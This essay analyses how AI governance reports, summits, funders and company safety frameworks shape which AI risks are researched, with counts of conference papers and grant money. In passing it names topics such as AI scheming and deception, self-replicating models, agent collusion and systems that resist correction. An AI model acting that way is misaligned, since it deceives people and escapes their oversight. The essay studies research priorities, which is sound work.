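Some of the UN panel's findings also seem to reflect its wider geographic membership. Eight of its 40 members are from Africa, whereas only three of the 30 countries that nominated advisers for the 2025 safety report were African. The preliminary report devotes a page to languages that AI handles badly. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". One panel member is Ethiopian, but there is no evidence that he suggested the example. The Assembly had also asked for attention to the gap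 between rich and poor countries, which may also explain why the report covers these languages.

The two editions of the safety report are a better test because the same process produced both. Between 2025 and 2026, the advisory panel lost the United States and gained no other country. The number of civil society organisations that reviewed the text rose from 19 to 30, according to the report's own lists, but five fewer risks had a section. This suggests that wider participation is not enough to widen the list of risks.

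The World Internet Conference report is the opposite kind of counterexample. Most of its contributors work in China, but it covers supply chains, privacy, malicious use, the gap between rich and poor countries, and loss of control.

The commissioning body's request seems to matter more than where the experts come from. The British government asked about the safety of advanced AI, while the General Assembly asked about "opportunities, risks and impacts". At least five members of the UN panel, including Bengio, had also worked on the safety report, as writers, advisers or chair. Bengio signed off a list of eight risks in February 2026 and co-chaired a panel whose list in July was far longer, so his own views can't explain the difference. Once the mandate covers a subject, a wider membership probably affects which examples the experts choose and how much space they give them.

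### The case for a narrow scope

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, argue that summits should concentrate on advanced AI because a clear scope avoids duplicating other bodies' work, attracts participants and makes progress easier. The same reasoning applies to reports. They think the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, succeeded partly because it dealt with one well-defined problem. They worry that a summit that takes on misinformation in general would get stuck in old arguments about how to regulate social media.

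The two 2026 reports support the point about depth. Bengio and colleagues spend about 52 pages on eight risks, more than six pages on each. The UN panel covers seven domains, from agriculture to child safety, in about 18 pages. A regulator who wants to know how strong the evidence on cyberattacks is will get a better answer from the narrower report.

The claim that a narrow scope helps rival states to cooperate is harder to confirm. The Singapore meeting and the International Dialogues had narrow agendas and brought American and Chinese scientists together. But the United States had a nominee on the advisory panel for the broad 2025 safety report and is not listed for the narrower 2026 one. It objected to the UN panel over sovereignty and the UN's role, not the number of risks. The UN panel estimates that the country has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers,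 so its absence matters more than that of most other countries.

Velasco and colleagues also suggest that the core agenda should come mainly from countries with significant capabilities in advanced AI, together with the leading companies. Other countries would join a second track on AI in the public interest. Bengio and Zeng were among the 30 authors, and two others worked for Google DeepMind. The arrangement would bring together the people who understand frontier systems, but countries that only experience the effects of those systems would have little say over which effects count as core risks.

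### Which risks have no other home

A narrow scope is easier to defend if another body has taken up the remaining risks and can act on them. Bias and privacy mostly meet this condition. The UN panel had no members when Bengio and colleagues pointed to it, but five months later it reported on both risks. The panel can't make rules about them, but neither can the safety report's contributors, so the only loss is that bias and privacy are covered in less depth.

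Expert reports also cover labour. Bengio and colleagues kept a section on it and found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for junior workers in AI-exposed jobs such as writing. The UN panel considers the evidence too limited for a clear conclusion. The people who label training data have received less attention. The panel includes their work in a global supply chain whose effects need "further investigation".

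Coverage of concentrated power as a risk depends heavily on the UN panel, which warns in only a few sentences that concentration could enable "authoritarian capture". The 2026 safety report no longer has a section on it, the Dialogues' red lines don't cover it, and companies that compete for market share have little reason to make it a shared research priority.

Military AI is the hardest case. It has its own diplomatic track, which includes the UN General Assembly resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. The resolution covers weapons and the systems that support military operations, but it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". The Assembly then excluded military AI from the scientific panel's remit. A general-purpose model used by both a hospital and an army therefore falls partly in each domain, and no UN body is responsible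 for assessing it as a whole. Diplomats may have needed this division to get any panel at all, since few armed forces would welcome 40 foreign scientists assessing their weapons.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the panel's working groups publish preliminary drafts of their reports before the final versions. Anyone could then compare the two, notice if a hazard had been dropped, and ask why.

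The division of labour between the reports may also be temporary. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference at a review in its 2027–28 session. If it narrowed those terms or let the panel lapse, the risks the safety report dropped in 2026 would again need someone to assess them.

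## Do these agendas decide which AI risks get studied?

A meeting's list of dangers can reach researchers in several ways. Participants take home a shared vocabulary, which funders use in calls for proposals. Governments set up institutes to test for the listed dangers, and companies write them into their safety policies. Training programmes steer newcomers towards the same problems, and conferences publish the results. If all these groups adopted the list unchanged, a hazard the meeting left out would go unstudied. There is fairly good evidence that funders and companies work from similar lists, but academic papers follow those lists much less closely.

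### Grants, institutes and training programmes

The most direct case is still the first round of AI safety grants in 2015, funded mostly by a guest at the Puerto Rico conference. Some people from those early meetings still fund the field. Jaan Tallinn, who helped pay for the conferences in 2015 and 2017, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly makes grants to reduce existential risk from AI. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from a grant-making platform, the fund recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025 and $63 million in its main round of 2026. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts AI's share of the 2025 money at 86%.

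Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Manifund estimates that Coefficient gave $409 million for AI safety in 2025, about 72% of the total among funders with figures for that year. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and in 2026 Moskovitz also supplied nearly half the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. A few donors therefore have a lot of influence, though they don't all have the same priorities. Tallinn's include speed limits and off-switches for AI, while the Swiss funder Macroscopic works on misuse and the welfare of AI systems.

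A funder with a narrow scope can directly limit which risks its grantees study. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which invites people to start new AI safety organisations and offers some of them $200 million or more. It automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so a plan to investigate unfair loan decisions would probably never reach a human reader. Its author could still apply to the government science agencies and civil-rights foundations that pay for other research on AI. Manifund's guide omits these because it covers only AI safety funders.

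Not all AI safety money goes to extreme risks. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience covers AI's effects on young people as well as biology, cybersecurity and model safety, and the foundation is developing a separate programme on economic effects. Manifund sorts the money by funder, not by risk, so readers can't tell from its totals how much anyone spent on biological weapons, for example.

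Government institutes also make grants. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of experts' views on research with human participants, cites this fund as an example of grants aimed mainly at technical work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). It argues that the wording of such calls for proposals discourages researchers from proposing studies of people. This is plausible, but it is hard to measure how many proposals were never written as a result.

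*Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians into the field, recommends two programmes that pair beginners with mentors, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, a series of workshops, and four funders, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the British institute. A mathematician who followed these recommendations could go from a first project to a first grant without meeting anyone who works on discrimination. This is not unusual for a specialised field, and the list does not show what trainees later studied.

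This network existed before the government summits. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) explains that Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety in 2023 as an "epistemic community" that had developed mainly outside universities, and whose members shared a commitment to long-term and catastrophic risks, common methods and overlapping funders. That description is now partly out of date. Silva and a co-author, Serena Oduro, studied ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Over the whole period, 97% of the safety papers appeared at the mainstream machine-learning and language conferences.

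### What company safety frameworks cover

The best-documented link is between the Seoul summit and company policies. At Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. A framework typically specifies which dangerous abilities a company will test for, which results require extra safeguards, and when the company would pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve frameworks that followed. Six other companies, including Mistral, had made the same promise but not published a framework.

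Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four types of risk, usually from the same short list. The table combines the comparison by Stelling and colleagues with what Silva reports about discrimination.

| Risk | Coverage | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | One of the usual four | Cohere rejects the radiological and nuclear parts |
| Cyberattacks | One of the usual four | None singled out |
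| Loss of control | One of the usual four; OpenAI tracks several forms, such as models that copy themselves | Cohere rejects autonomy and self-replication; most companies offer research plans, not safeguards |
| Harmful manipulation | One of the usual four, but only Google DeepMind covers all four | Most companies that exclude it do not explain why |
| Discrimination | NVIDIA and Cohere | Most frameworks have no trigger for it |
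| Risks nobody has identified yet | Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA hint that tests might find some | No company commits to a process for finding them |

The companies seldom explain why they leave a risk out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 score above 10% for documenting their reasons. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, such as plausibility, measurability and severity, but do not explain why the excluded risks fail them. Cohere does explain why it rejects self-replication, saying that the research lacks mature methods and clear theories of how the harm would occur. A company could use the same argument to leave out any hazard that nobody has paid to study, and leaving it out could keep it unstudied, as the idea of undone science suggests.

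NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also singles out these two companies for looking beyond catastrophes. Yet Stelling and colleagues give NVIDIA an overall score of 16% and Cohere 8%, the lowest of the twelve.

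Those scores come from a demanding standard based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the highest, Anthropic's, is only 34%. The four types of risk the standard suggests companies cover don't include discrimination, so a company probably gains little by including it. Stelling and her colleagues did the study at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. They assessed what companies promised on paper, which may differ from what the companies do.

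Omissions from a developer's framework have begun to matter legally. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but this fine doesn't apply to commitments the framework leaves out. This nearly meets the fourth condition for a dropped risk, that later decisions rely on the gap. Omitting discrimination, which other laws already forbid, is less serious than omitting a hazard such as manipulation, for which a user may have no obvious legal remedy.

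The Seoul summit probably prompted several companies to write frameworks, but it may not have determined which risks they covered. METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's framework to September 2023, two months before Bletchley and eight months before Seoul. At least one company had therefore settled on an approach before ministers met, and companies may also have influenced the summits. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which has since reached version 3.4.

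### Which risks appear in academic papers

If summits and company frameworks strongly steered academic research, there should be many papers on weapons and loss of control. At the leading conferences there are very few. Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025. The models confirmed 2,182 as mainly about safety and 4,226 as mainly about ethics, and gave each one a main topic. These are some of the largest and smallest topics:

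| Topic | Field | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Ethics | 949 |
| Fairness in who gets what, such as loans or jobs | Ethics | 883 |
| Interpretability, or how a model works inside | Safety | 761 |
| Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its faults | Safety | 422 |
| Alignment training | Safety | 398 |
| Misinformation and public debate | Ethics | 187 |
| Labour and data work | Ethics | 58 |
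| Environmental and societal impact | Ethics | 33 |
| Surveillance and policing | Ethics | 27 |
| Scheming and deception by AI | Safety | 14 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 11 |
| Control, or limiting what a disobedient model can do | Safety | 2 |
| Biological risk | Safety | 1 |

The last four topics are the closest to what ministers discussed at Bletchley and Seoul, and together account for 28 papers, or 1.3% of the safety total. Silva argues that company frameworks determine which evaluations people build, and that evaluations in turn shape which research gets funded and published. Only eleven papers in six years were mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities, so if Silva is right, the effect had hardly reached these conferences by 2025.

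The count understates interest in extreme risks. Many interpretability researchers presumably worry about loss of control, but Silva assigns each paper only one main topic. Much safety research also appears first as preprints and blog posts, and some of it never reaches a conference. Even so, the agendas seem to have had more influence on the reasons people give for technical research than on its subjects.

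*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews research from before the government summits. Its search of two databases ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh narrowed 2,783 papers to 383 and sorted these by eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual data that can cause a model to make errors. The next largest groups dealt with poor monitoring of AI systems and badly specified systems. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as systems that resist correction, and included a few papers on existential risk.

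Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research was much broader than the debate about extinction suggested. This result is partly due to their search for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which was bound to find many papers on robustness to noise. The search would have missed a paper on discriminatory software that used none of these words. Still, their review suggests that extreme risks were already a small part of peer-reviewed research before Bletchley.

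Lists of AI risks are much broader than research on them. *The AI risk repository* (2024), an MIT database, sorts the risks in such lists into seven domains, from discrimination to failures of AI systems. The average list covers 67% of these domains, or between four and five. The people who draw up these lists therefore tend to know about a wide range of risks, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why researchers neglect some of them.

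The effect of AI on people's minds is a clear example of a neglected risk. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on harms to cognition or mental health. They found only two on addiction and none on deskilling, in which people lose abilities they hand over to AI. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, but it would have to miss a great many to change this conclusion. Companies also wrote little about these harms in the technical reports on their models.

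### Two fields or two labels

Whether AI safety researchers neglect discrimination depends partly on how AI safety is defined. Silva's rules classify most research on social bias as ethics rather than safety, and only eight of the 2,182 papers they classify as safety mention race. None names Black communities. Chalkidis and Søgaard instead count discrimination and hate speech as an AI safety topic, and find that it is one of the two main ones at many of the same conferences.

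Silva acknowledges that the result is partly true by construction, and so also examined the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race. Only three describe racial harm as a safety problem. Some of the others found that safety measures cause harm. For example, filters that block toxic language can work badly for speakers of African American English. A fault in a safety filter seems to be a safety problem too.

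In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They object to defining the field by catastrophes from future systems and to treating it as a branch of safety engineering. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also want a broader field, but they favour the engineering view because they think it would make the field more welcoming.

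A definition that includes every harm from AI would make it harder for a funder to reject a proposal on discrimination as out of scope. The funder would have to argue that the harm was less serious, less neglected or harder to reduce than the alternatives, and the applicant could dispute those reasons. The funder would still have to decide which harms to study first.

Safety and ethics researchers also collaborate mostly within their own field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences, then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the selected papers. About 83% of the collaborations were between authors in the same field. Links of up to five co-authors connected 16.9% of the pairs of one safety and one ethics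 researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

The two groups are still connected, though, because 51% of these authors had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also write that a few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure is 53% even with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration would exist in any network of the same shape.

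*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score how seriously 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers engaged with the other field. The model classed 95.4% of them as disengaged. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Only 32 papers attacked it outright, and most of those were ethics papers.

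Describing disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to engage seems too strong. Most papers in any specialised subject ignore the neighbouring ones, and somebody who studies corrupted data may have no reason to mention discrimination. The differences in subject are more informative. Racial disparities, software that manages workers and automated decisions that people cannot appeal came up almost only in ethics papers. Collusion between AI agents, and outsiders tampering with the reward signals an agent learns from, came up almost only in safety papers. Both fields studied models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and, increasingly, malicious use. A convener who invites researchers from only one field will therefore miss some hazards that researchers in the other know well.

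### Does extreme risk crowd out present harms?

Critics of the Bletchley summit feared that its focus on catastrophe would distract people from harms AI was already causing. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue more generally that influential governance agendas make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

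In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract the public from those harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated different outcomes of AI on measures such as likelihood and size of impact.

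Reading about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not lower their ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. Overall, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. The drop did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger. Overall, the evidence is against the distraction claim, at least for a single reading of a few headlines.

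These experiments measured public concern. Research effort could behave differently, because a participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, while a funder who spends money on one has less left for the other.

Silva counted 318 ethics papers at the ten conferences in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, a rise from just under 5% of accepted papers to 6%. Papers that focus on race grew from 17 to 69 and remained a steady share of ethics research. By this rough measure, the rise of AI safety did not shrink research on present harms across the ten conferences as a whole. At the machine-learning and language conferences, however, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% in 2025, while the share of safety papers reached 6.4%.

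Safety research might still have slowed the growth of ethics research by competing for people and money. But few of the safety papers were directly about catastrophe, so the competition came mainly from work on interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups in their abstracts. If anything crowded out research on present harms, it was probably technical work on models in general.

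### Other reasons why some risks get more research

Meetings and research programmes can resemble each other because the same people pay for both. Open Philanthropy had already made AI risk a priority when it helped fund the 2015 grants, and would probably have funded the subject without the Puerto Rico conference. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for detecting loss of control from public information, warns that AI safety philanthropists have particular assumptions about the nature and timing of the risk, and notes that most of the money comes from the United States, with Britain second. The paper does not measure these assumptions, but Project Tailwind's filter is consistent with its claim about them.

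Companies also have their own reasons to focus on certain risks. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that companies start with harms that could get them fined or drive customers away, such as illegal content and false answers. Companies have no obvious financial reason to encourage people to use a chatbot less, even if some users are becoming dependent on it. University researchers tend to follow the companies, which have more money, computing power and talent. This account fits the lack of papers on addiction, but Chalkidis and Søgaard admit that it is "heavily based on our perception".

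There is better evidence that ease of measurement influences which AI risks get studied than that conference agendas do. *Studying People to Study AI* estimates that a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, whereas a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A researcher can find a toxic answer in one piece of text, but needs a year, a comparison group and many volunteers to find out whether students write worse after a year with a chatbot.

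Studying people costs more than using automated metrics, which should push both fields toward automated metrics, and it seems to. In Silva's count, 94% of safety papers and 69% of ethics papers rely on automated metrics, while about 1% of safety papers and 10% of ethics papers study people. Cost could also explain why deskilling is so little studied, although researchers and journalists outside technical AI have written a lot about it. A focus on extreme risk explains this gap less well, because hundreds of papers study other present harms, such as discrimination.

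Lack of access probably explains some of the gaps at the other end of the list. Few university researchers can examine a model before its release or without its safeguards, so companies and government institutes do much of the testing for dangerous capabilities. Chalkidis and Søgaard also point out that academics lack datasets and benchmarks for some malicious uses. Publishing a detailed dataset on how to make a biological weapon would be dangerous, so the subject may never produce many conference papers, even if ministers put it on their agendas.

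AI itself also changed with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Papers on generative AI at the leading conferences rose from about 900 that year to 9,000 in 2025, according to Chalkidis and Søgaard. By their broad definition, safety papers rose from about 600 to more than 2,000, or from 9% to 12% of the total. The new models may explain much of the growth in safety research. Experiments on deception would also have been difficult before models could deceive people.

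By Silva's narrower definition, the number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. The Bletchley summit came just before this rise but did not necessarily cause it. 2024 was also the second year after ChatGPT, and researchers had written their papers for the earliest conferences of 2024 before the summit took place.

### How to test for an agenda effect

One way to separate these explanations is to compare research before and after an influential body changes its list of risks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped several risks from the International AI Safety Report, including bias, privacy and copyright, and added a section on human autonomy, a subject close to deskilling. Researchers could count the grants and papers on each risk for several years before and after that date. If the report influences research, work on human autonomy should speed up and work on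 the dropped risks should slow down, compared with risks whose place in the report didn't change.

If new AI capabilities drive research, the trends should change after major model releases rather than after the February 2026 report. Bengio and colleagues may also have added human autonomy to the report because researchers were already becoming interested in it. If research on human autonomy began to rise before the report came out, that would be evidence against the report as the cause.

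A funder could run a cleaner experiment by sending each researcher one of two versions of a call for proposals, chosen at random. One version would list weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of AI risk, and the other would add discrimination, deskilling and surveillance. Both would offer real funding on the same terms. The funder would then compare the subjects researchers proposed.

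If 10% of the proposals under the narrow wording were about present harms, and the broad wording raised this to 20%, the funder would need about 200 proposals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Future of Life Institute received nearly 300 proposals in 2015, when the field was tiny, so a large funder could probably attract 400 now.

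The funder could also randomly vary the maximum grant and whether winners would get access to unreleased models. It could then use the same 400 proposals to test the effects of wording, cost and access, as long as it assigned all three independently. If larger grants led to many more studies of people but the wording made no difference, cost would be the better explanation.

This experiment would not show whether summits influence the funders who write the calls. To find out, someone would have to check the funders' dated drafts and internal emails to see whether a risk entered their plans before or after it appeared on a summit agenda.
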